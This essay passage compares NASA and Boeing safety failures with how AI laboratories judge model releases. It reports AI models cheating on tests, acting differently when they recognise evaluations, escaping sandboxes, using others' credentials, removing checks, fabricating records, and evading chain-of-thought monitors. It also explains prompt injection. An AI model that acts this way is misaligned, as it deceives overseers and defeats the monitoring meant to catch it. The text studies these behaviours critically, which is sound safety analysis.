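Boeing also deceived its regulator. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The two had learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the group had been told, and withheld this. The group removed MCAS from its report, so pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the two technical pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

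Concealment points to misconduct, because people who honestly regard something as normal have little reason to hide it. Someone who hides a fact from a regulator probably expects the regulator to object. NASA's booster engineers, by contrast, documented the burned O-rings in charts that they presented to reviewers, although the charts became less detailed at higher levels of review.

Boeing badly wanted to avoid simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required it. An employee could conceal the change to MCAS to avoid triggering that discount and still sincerely believe that the plane was safe. Most likely, employees were deceptive about training but honestly misjudged the hazard.

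Normalization and deception need different remedies. Prosecution may deter deception, but it won't help an engineer who believes a bad assumption. An outside reviewer can't use the four questions if the company controls the file and has omitted information. At NASA, most of the evidence was available to people who did not understand its importance, whereas the FAA's training group never got the evidence it needed about MCAS.

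### The Artemis II heat shield

The dispute over Artemis II is unusual because critics accused NASA of normalizing deviance before anyone knew the outcome. The mission sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Their Orion capsule's heat shield was made of Avcoat, which burns away gradually as the capsule enters the atmosphere.

The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, packed into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. Orion flew with a similar shield in 2014. NASA then replaced the honeycomb with large blocks, which were easier to make. Pam Melroy, a former NASA deputy administrator, told CNN that the change "was really all about producibility" (Wattles, 2026, *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw*).

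The block design first flew on Artemis I in 2022, without a crew. Chunks of charred material broke off instead of burning away evenly. By then, workers had already fitted a shield of the same design to the Artemis II capsule. Gas could escape through it even less easily than through the damaged one, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. Replacing it would have added a long delay to an already late program. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

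The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance* argued that NASA, by avoiding the conditions that caused the damage, was accepting "deviation from the desired standard". It compared NASA to pilots who habitually land too far down the runway. Nearly all such landings end safely, so a pilot can easily come to treat them as standard.

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident, made a more detailed case in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026). He accused NASA of repeating the reasoning behind both shuttle accidents and cited Vaughan on the pressures facing its engineers.

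#### Did NASA understand the damage?

NASA had a much better explanation for the heat shield damage than it had for the O-ring damage. On Artemis I, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out, and came in again. Between the dips the heating slowed, but heat already in the shield kept producing gas. NASA concluded that the gas could not escape through the shield's Avcoat material, so pressure built up and cracked it. Earlier tests missed the problem because they used higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight, according to FOX Weather's *Artemis II's safe return hinges on its heat shield*.

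Investigators reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, which blasts samples with extremely hot gas, and took about 200 samples from the shield. According to Solar Daily, areas that were more permeable before the flight lost no char. This is the sort of evidence needed to answer the first question, because the explanation accounts for both where the damage occurred and where it didn't.

Camarda thought the explanation was incomplete. He pointed to a NASA chart showing that about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first period of heating, before the pause that NASA blamed. He also criticized NASA's tool for predicting cracks, which engineers had calibrated on samples four to six inches across, while the shield was 16.5 feet wide. It could predict where a crack might start but not whether it would grow and break off a piece. He concluded that the new path "would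 do little to prevent spallation", the breaking-off of pieces.

Both sides had therefore made predictions that could be tested against the flight. NASA expected less damage than on Artemis I. Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, had said before the return that the shield would lose some char, but not nearly as much. Camarda expected the new path to make little difference.

#### What the flight showed

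The crew returned safely. NASA later reported nine places where the Artemis II shield had lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I. It said the shield's performance matched preflight predictions, though it was still testing samples of the material.

The safe return alone is weak evidence about the risk. After a single success, the formula gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the chance of failure. The heat-shield engineer Ed Pope had told Scientific American that the risk of the shield failing was between one in five and one in 50, and that the mission would probably succeed. By his figures, the crew had an 80 to 98 percent chance of coming home safely, so their return is no reason to think he was wrong.

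The amount of damage is much better evidence. NASA's explanation implied that a different path would reduce the damage, and the damage fell by a factor of about ten even though the shield was less permeable than the first. Camarda's main prediction was wrong. He may still be right that NASA's tools could not model how cracks spread, because an engineer can identify the correct cause and still model the details poorly.

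NASA's claim to have predicted the result warrants caution. Hu's public forecast was loose, and outsiders can't easily check how precise the internal predictions were because, according to Camarda, NASA redacted almost all of the independent review's report. *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74* reports that Paul Hill, who led that review, called the shield's condition "highly satisfying", but his approval adds little because he had supported NASA's conclusions before the flight.

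#### How NASA made the decision

NASA does worse on whether the evidence could have stopped the flight. Camarda attended a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026 and writes that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened it by saying the decision was final. Camarda says he was not allowed to present his case. He also found a figure in the review's report showing that pieces had broken off a sample in a 2019 arc-jet test, three years before Artemis I. When he raised it, an official replied that hindsight is 20/20. If his account is accurate, NASA had missed the start of the trend.

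Camarda's account gives only one side, and he was angry. Hill thought that the critics lacked information and said his own team had needed weeks to understand the problem, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*. That is a fair reason to give his team's judgment more weight, but also a reason to publish more, since NASA had restricted the documents that the critics were missing. In case NASA was wrong about the damage, its engineers also studied what would happen if large chunks of the shield came off completely, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*. Camarda dismissed this part of the case as a "Hail Mary".

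NASA also kept treating the damage as a departure from its standard. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, supported the flight but told Wattles, "This is a deviant heat shield," and said NASA would not want to give it to its astronauts. Someone who has normalized a fault doesn't usually talk that way. NASA also changed how it makes the blocks for Artemis III so that gas can escape more evenly, so the damaged shield did not become the baseline for the next one the way burned O-rings had. The new blocks are still unproven, and because Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit, they won't be exposed to the heat of a return from the Moon until a later mission.

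The engineering of Artemis II looks more like learning than normalization, but the process is harder to defend. NASA could have gotten the same measurements from an uncrewed flight on the new path, without risking four lives. Whether that would have been worth the delay and expense depends on how large the risk was, which can't be determined from the nine damaged spots.

### The hindsight objection

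After a disaster, investigators know which anomaly mattered and can trace it through the files to every meeting where someone accepted it. NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle, and nobody wrote a report on how it had normalized those. If organizations that avoid disaster accept anomalies in the same way, then finding this pattern in the records leading up to an accident does very little to explain why the accident happened.

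The near-miss experiments support this objection. People judged the same manager more harshly when the spacecraft failed, and investigators looking back at a lost shuttle may be just as unfair to its engineers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to describe the foam strikes as they had looked to NASA's staff at the time, and conceded that the importance of the foam and the O-rings became clear "only in retrospect". It also compared them with problems that NASA had grounded the shuttle to fix, such as faulty wiring and cracked balls in the tie rods that supported the fuel lines.

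The comparison shows that NASA didn't accept everything. But it leaves out the most useful group, the problems that NASA correctly judged to be minor. Without them, no one can say how often NASA's reasoning about the foam would have led to the right answer.

Research outside NASA doesn't fill the gap. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in 2021, excluding papers that discussed only the shuttle, and found 33 papers on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, and the others covered fields such as oil, rail, aviation and firefighting. The reviewers found the same themes, including production pressure and a lack of bad consequences, in many industries and combined them into a model.

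The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The reviewers describe the literature as mostly conceptual, and label 13 of the 33 papers that way. They did not use a formal tool to judge the quality of the studies, because such tools do not suit conceptual papers, and treated a paper's presence in the databases as enough evidence of quality. Many of the papers use Vaughan's idea to interpret a case, so finding her themes in them does not independently confirm it.

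Many of the papers with data also started from cases of harm. One analyzed 34 malpractice claims, another 25 incidents in cosmetic surgery, and a third 54 accidents in the food industry. Studies like these can show that people had grown used to a danger before someone was hurt, but not how often people grow used to a danger without anyone being hurt. As the reviewers describe them, none of the 33 papers compared organizations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

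A few studies looked at ordinary work. Researchers who observed and interviewed train drivers found that the drivers had changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could run faster. In another study, experienced pilots said they had become used to flying in bad weather. These studies are better answers to the hindsight objection because the researchers did not have to begin with a crash. But they are small, with 28 participants each.

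Sedlar and colleagues also define normalization of deviance as repeatedly departing from standard procedures without suffering for it. That definition fits the train drivers better than it fits NASA's booster engineers. The evidence that people get used to breaking rules is therefore stronger than the evidence for Vaughan's more surprising claim about people who follow the rules. Her claim still depends heavily on two accidents at one agency.

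Making the charge before the outcome is known partly answers the hindsight objection, but only if the critic says what would count against the charge. The Space Review accused NASA of normalizing deviance but also said the flight would probably not end in catastrophe, so a safe return could not refute the accusation, though a disaster would have seemed to confirm it. Camarda's claim that the new path would barely reduce the damage was more useful because it could be tested, and the flight showed that it was wrong.

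## How an AI laboratory could come to accept concerning model behaviour

NASA decided before each launch whether the damage from earlier flights was a reason to stop. A frontier laboratory makes a similar decision each time it finishes a model, and by then its testers may already know that the model sometimes cheats or takes unauthorized actions. The staff could normalize this deviance just by judging each model mainly by comparison with the previous one, even if nobody hid the findings or stopped caring about them.

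### From test to release

Testers start by looking for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, and whether the model could speed up AI research. Anthropic also assessed the model's alignment, meaning how closely it behaves as its developers intend, and its conduct as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

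If the tests find a problem, the company can retrain the model, block some requests, limit who gets access, or monitor the model in use. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated the model more strictly, required alignment tests before staff could use it, and extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to outside customers whose models use tools.

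Staff then judge the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases this judgment on eight claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is briefer and describes safeguards designed to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Both judgments are close to what NASA meant by "acceptable risk".

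| | Shuttle boosters | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Inspectors find a burned O-ring after a flight | Testers find bad behavior before release, or staff notice it in internal use |
| Mitigation | New putty, a stronger leak check | More training, blocked requests, limited access, monitoring |
| Remaining risk | Contractor and NASA certify that the joint is safe to fly | Company decides that the risk is acceptable under its own policy |
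| Record | Charts for internal reviews | A public system card |
| Launch | The shuttle flies with the same kind of joint | Company releases a new model and keeps observing it |
| Next baseline | Damage accepted on earlier flights | Results from earlier models |

AI laboratories have two advantages over NASA. Outsiders can read the system card, and the company can restrict or withdraw a model that behaves badly after release, while NASA could not call back a shuttle once the boosters had ignited. The laboratories and NASA are most alike in how they choose the next baseline.

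### A hypothetical moving baseline

Suppose a laboratory runs four successive models through the same test and counts how often each takes unauthorized actions. The laboratory's rule is that a new model may have up to twice its predecessor's rate. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Runs with unauthorized actions | Multiple of predecessor's rate | "Up to twice" rule | Fixed 1 percent limit |
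|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | – | – | Pass |
| B | 0.9% | 1.8 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 1.6% | 1.8 | Pass | Stop |
| D | 2.9% | 1.8 | Pass | Stop |

Every new model passes under the laboratory's rule, although the rate has risen 5.8-fold. A fixed limit of 1 percent would have stopped the third model. Nobody proposed accepting a rate of 2.9 percent, and a reviewer who had seen only models A and D might well have objected.

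The rule limits how fast the rate can grow but sets no maximum. If six successors each used the full allowance, the rate would rise from 0.5 percent to 32 percent.

Chance makes the trend harder to see. If the laboratory ran each model 1,000 times, it would count 5, 9, 16 and 29 unauthorized actions. Neither the increase from 5 to 9 nor the one from 9 to 16 is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the reviewers could honestly report that they had found no clear change from the previous model. The increase from 5 to 29 is far too large to attribute to chance. Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor is therefore more likely to miss a slow deterioration than comparing it with an earlier model.

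Fixed limits have their own problems. Someone has to choose the number, possibly with little evidence, and the number loses its meaning if the test changes. A laboratory that switches to harder tasks may record a higher rate of unauthorized actions from a model that is no worse. A limit can also be too loose, since a 1 percent limit would allow unauthorized actions in 10,000 of a million runs.

### How Anthropic compares new models with old ones

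Anthropic has several lines of Claude models, including Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos. Each Fable and Mythos pair shares one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's system cards compare new models with earlier ones throughout, but they don't use a rule as crude as the one in the example.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 based its overall conclusion partly on the finding that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable existing one. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", which still compared the risk with an older baseline. Two months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that it had assessed Fable 5 as very low risk and that Opus 5 had "no new concerning alignment properties". This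 resembles NASA's instruction to reviewers to establish how each flight differed from previous missions. The argument is sound if the assessment of Fable 5 was right, but it does not check that assessment.

Anthropic raised its official risk assessment from "very low" to "low" when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. People who no longer saw such incidents as warnings would have had little reason to raise the assessment. Anthropic still released the models, and kept the assessment at "low" for Opus 5.5 three weeks later and for Mythos 5.2 in November.

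For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic presented its alignment argument as a "delta", a list of changes to the argument for earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic found some of its claims weaker because the model was more capable, but thought its conclusions still had enough other support. He liked the format and tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but feared that the format would let old arguments stand for too long "as each marginal change is written off". He also asked what results on biology and cybersecurity would have changed Anthropic's mind.

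The danger in the hypothetical is the same, except that the laboratory carries an argument from model to model rather than a rate. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall also kept a written case for flying and updated it after each damaged O-ring. Updating an argument is efficient when a company releases models this often, but it works only if someone occasionally rebuilds the argument from the beginning and asks whether it would still persuade a newcomer.

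### Reward hacking

Anthropic gave reward hacking its own section in August 2025, in the system card addendum for Claude Opus 4.1. By February 2026, Anthropic listed it as part of the alignment assessment for Opus 4.6. A permanent section on a problem may reflect continuing vigilance, or staff may have come to expect the problem, and readers cannot tell which from the section heading.

*Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated in ways that testers had not seen in earlier models. In one case, the model's own notes attributed a good score to luck. Anthropic checked every transcript, left runs with validation problems out of the final scores, and had people verify every perfect score. These checks keep cheating from inflating a model's measured ability, but the cheating itself is still just as concerning.

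Cheating did more damage to the measurements in June 2026, when METR (2026), which tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

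METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement, although its usual rule would have let it publish only the 11.3-hour figure. In doing so, it avoided treating the anomaly as routine. But it still had to judge Sol's abilities, and it relied partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That may well have been correct, but METR was relying partly on past experience in place of a test that had failed.

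According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that Sol had cheated on tasks. The company started releasing the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June.

METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

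This reasoning makes sense, but it is awkward for anyone who has to decide on a release, because a high rate of detected cheating shows that the monitoring works, while a low rate may mean that it doesn't. A company that remembered only that detection is a sign of working monitoring could find any amount of cheating reassuring. METR said outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell honest improvement from concealment. It also warned readers not to treat its own evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

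Rates of bad behavior fell after June, at least in the companies' own tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Anthropic ran models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and recorded how often they used credentials or files placed outside it. The rate was 39 percent for Mythos 5, 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

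The cheating, flags and sandbox escapes reported by METR, OpenAI and Anthropic respectively are different behaviors in different tests, so they can't be combined into one trend. Anthropic's series is the most informative because it compares successive models on one test, and it is strong evidence against a simple account of drift. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because models could complete most of the 1,800 or more scenarios only by escaping. The series also shows a weakness of relative baselines that remains even when models improve, because a reviewer who compared a model only with its predecessor would have counted a rate of 21 percent as good news.

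### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic was investigating evaluation awareness by November 2025, when it mentioned the issue in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The following March, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) described cases in which a model recognized a web-research test and obtained its answers. The company acknowledged that this raised questions about the integrity of such tests.

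Reports of models' awareness of being tested then became more frequent. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, reports that Mythos Preview commented on being tested about 30 percent more often than Opus 4.6 had. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. According to thezvi, one measurement showed Opus 4.8 mentioning tests more often than recent predecessors and an automated audit showed the reverse, but Anthropic was confident that the audit was wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic described the awareness that Sonnet 5 expressed as "significantly higher than in prior models".

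Anthropic had meanwhile changed how it measured whether its models knew they were being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company began looking inside Mythos Preview for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. This was an improvement, because silent recognition is harder to detect than recognition the model mentions. But it also meant that readers could no longer track a single measure from 2025 onward.

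Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The LessWrong user cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning a link to a concrete choice. These percentages are not comparable with the 30 percent rise for Mythos Preview, which was a relative increase in written comments.

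cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimated whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader who learns that the figure rose from 36 to 43 percent can't tell how far to discount the rest of the results.

Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse. In November 2026, the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real use, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real cases. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

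The likely reason is that many models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs in which they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of runs in which they thought they should resist malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result still counts against assuming that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

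An outside experiment on Fable 5.2 suggested the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the tester peralice (2026) put models in a situation designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment measured behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The tester had spent only a couple of days on the work and called the results very tentative.

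Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, may therefore have escaped the sandbox less often because it suspected a test, but the other figures suggest that this is not the main explanation. Opus 5.5 escaped in only 3.3 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1, although the two had almost the same awareness scores. Most of the improvement therefore appeared in a model that was not unusually aware. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sandbox test and the audit used different scenarios.

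Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 even though they more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. The company acknowledged that this made their behavior in real use harder to predict. It said it also relied on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the models' internal workings. Using extra evidence is reasonable when a test is weaker, as long as the models' awareness of being tested has not distorted that evidence too.

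### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating or deception. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called this a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a related measurement with GPT-5.4 to test whether a model could deliberately control its own chain of thought, because a model that can might keep incriminating material out of it. According to gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* (2026), the model did poorly, which OpenAI considered encouraging for safety. Six months later, Forkast reported that the score had risen from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra, a change for the worse by OpenAI's reasoning in March.

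OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, the extent to which monitors can detect misbehavior from the chain of thought, in Astra's system card, and did not reinterpret the measure to suit the result. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's across most lengths of output. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI wrote, "we take the trend seriously".

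OpenAI released the model with more monitoring and kept investigating. It argued that most of the worrying results came from tests in which people had told the model to hide, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Both points are relevant, but the monitors read the chain of thought along with the model's other activity, so OpenAI was relying more on monitoring just as one of the monitors' main sources of evidence had become less dependable. NASA managers had similarly kept counting on the second O-ring after Marshall had formally stopped treating it as a dependable backup.

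The Astra results also resemble what METR warned about in June. The new model was flagged less often for misbehavior, but it was also less likely to write down anything incriminating. Better alignment could explain the drop in flags, though some of the drop could instead come from the model leaving less written evidence. OpenAI's other tests favor real improvement, since Astra also took fewer potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, where testers can check what a model did as well as what it wrote.

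### Where the comparison with rockets breaks down

Everyone at NASA could see that a burned O-ring departed from the boosters' design. AI developers train a model on examples and feedback, without a design specification for how often it may cheat. Anthropic has a written constitution for Claude, and cheema quotes its request that the model behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. That request sets a standard but doesn't specify how much deviation is acceptable. Critics who accuse a laboratory of normalization therefore need another baseline, such as the company's first statement that a behavior was worrying.

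NASA flew the same basic joint 25 times, while Anthropic released at least seven new models or pairs of models between Opus 4.8 on 28 May and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Anthropic could fix a problem in the next model within weeks, whereas Thiokol's task force never got a redesigned joint onto a shuttle before the accident. But the good behavior of old models is weaker evidence about a new model than the joint's past flights were about its next flight. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic used experience with prior models, which resembles the "experience base" at Marshall, as one of four arguments that its current models were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

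AI laboratories get much more data from the use of their models than NASA got from 24 shuttle flights. They can study thousands of tasks and measure even uncommon behaviours. This helps with small, detectable failures, but much less with a catastrophe that would happen only once or with behaviour that a model conceals.

An O-ring behaves the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, testers can't safely assume that more testing will give them a more accurate picture of its behaviour. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's explanation that "safer than its predecessor" means a model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

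Finally, models now help judge other models. Anthropic used a judge model to score evaluation awareness, and its *Risk Report* includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Models can review at a larger scale. OpenAI gave automated auditors large amounts of computing power to look for failures, and Infobae reports that the auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and fabricating records. But a judge may share the blind spots of the model it judges, especially if the same company trained both, whereas NASA's reviewers came from outside the booster group.

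People are sometimes worse judges of model behaviour than automated graders. When a grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader, because the model seemed so honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, so the warning peralice had nearly dismissed was correct.

### Precedents that spread

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in December 2025. He wrote about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes his argument that companies treat a model's output as reliable although they know it isn't. They let the model take consequential actions, usually without incident, and over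 time they reduce or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

Rehberger's argument is mainly about how companies build and use products, and less about whether a laboratory should release a model. A laboratory could measure prompt injection carefully and improve its models' resistance, as OpenAI reported doing with Astra, while its customers gave those models more access than the improvement justified. He also leans toward the popular meaning of normalization, in which people relax precautions they know about. But his central point applies to laboratories too, and follows from the arithmetic of safe flights. thezvi likewise warned that the lack of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets other reasons to think the risk is growing.

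An AI company can take precedents from its competitors as well as from its own history, whereas NASA's precedent for flying with a burned O-ring came from earlier flights in the same program. Astra used looped transformers, which pass information repeatedly through the same layers. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about OpenAI making the technique normal, because other companies might extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

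### Open reporting as a rival explanation

Much of this record exists because the companies published it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, headlines focused on a fictional test scenario in which the model often chose blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had reported the finding in a 120-page system card and launched the model with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, called the disclosure transparent and argued that the public needed more of it. System cards that describe more bad behavior each year may therefore show that testers are looking harder and hiding less.

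That answers a charge of concealment well, but a charge of normalization only partly. Booster engineers also documented burned O-rings in detail, and their charts became the justification for the next flight. The important difference is that a system card is public. cheema could point out that Anthropic had not measured the effect of evaluation awareness, and thezvi could ask what result would have crossed a threshold, before any disaster had shown which anomaly mattered. Almost nobody outside the shuttle program could have asked Marshall about the 0.090-inch limit.

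Publication protects against normalization only if companies keep publishing and someone can act on the criticism that follows. Goldman worried that the backlash against Anthropic would lead its competitors to disclose less. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model.

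## Whether the incidents and rule changes of 2025 and 2026 show normalization

AI companies have revised their safety policies several times since early 2025, and in 2026 they reported incidents in which their models broke into other organizations' computers. A company that loosens a rule or carries on after an incident may be learning from experience or getting used to danger.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are predisposed to drift toward failure even if they care about safety. They draw on the Challenger launch, the 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and identify four mechanisms that they think are also at work in AI:

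- **Production pressure.** Competition among a few companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work feel like an obstacle. People who want to slow down have to prove their case.
- **False assurance from success.** When a company releases a model and no catastrophe follows, it takes this as evidence that the model and its tests were sound.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information, so a worrying test result may never influence the release decision.
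- **Weakened oversight.** Companies write, apply and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them, and most of the expertise needed to check their work is inside the companies.

The comparison with NASA is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is thin. Barkett and colleagues cite four works to support their claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA. Three date from 2014 to 2018, years before ChatGPT, so they can't document how today's companies make decisions.

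Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected in March 2025 to a company post about its approach to safety. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025), he thought this approach favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Robert Lund believed he faced much the same standard on the night before Challenger's launch. But Brundage was interpreting a statement of philosophy, and he did not describe a particular release that OpenAI had approved by that standard.

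Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof", and that policy revisions and the departures of safety researchers could come from organizations learning under difficult conditions rather than from normalization. They also acknowledge that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They reply that awareness does not prevent normalization if the organization's structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

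Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for telling learning from normalization of deviance, but leave it to future research. If companies are learning, their policy revisions should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses that let a company adjust to its competitors should become more entrenched.

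### Applying the test to policy revisions

The table covers four important revisions, which are too few for a statistical test but enough to show some problems with interpreting the changes as normalization.

| Date | Change | What came before | Company's reason | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card | The risk landscape might change | The policy guarantees no safeguards |
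| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models earlier that month | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead | Voluntary pauses are over |
| August 2026 | OpenAI adds rules for escalating and stopping misaligned behavior | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Early signals could have brought a faster response | The company had failed to act on warnings |
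| November 2026 | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | AI sped up its research; it sold shares to the public | Slow the process by which AI improves AI | The company is protecting its market position |

OpenAI's competitor clause is in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before relaxing a requirement under the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Coggins and others whose title includes the claim that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

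Anthropic's February revision went further. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

Both revisions fit the normalization prediction because they make a company's precautions depend partly on what its competitors do. The August revision fits learning because it followed an incident and addressed weaknesses the incident exposed. The November revision could fit either normalization or learning.

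#### What the test leaves out

The timing of a revision is weak evidence in an industry that releases new models every few weeks. Almost any revision will come soon after a competitive event, and in 2026 most would come soon after a safety incident too. A researcher could improve the test by deciding in advance which events count and how soon afterward a revision must come.

The test also leaves out a third explanation, that a company deliberately gave up some safety to keep up with its competitors. Normalization involves no such choice, but Anthropic decided to drop its pledge, published the new policy and gave a reason. Critics may object to that decision, but staff could make it without misreading a warning sign. The 2025 and 2026 competitor provisions are therefore good evidence of production pressure and much weaker evidence of normalization.

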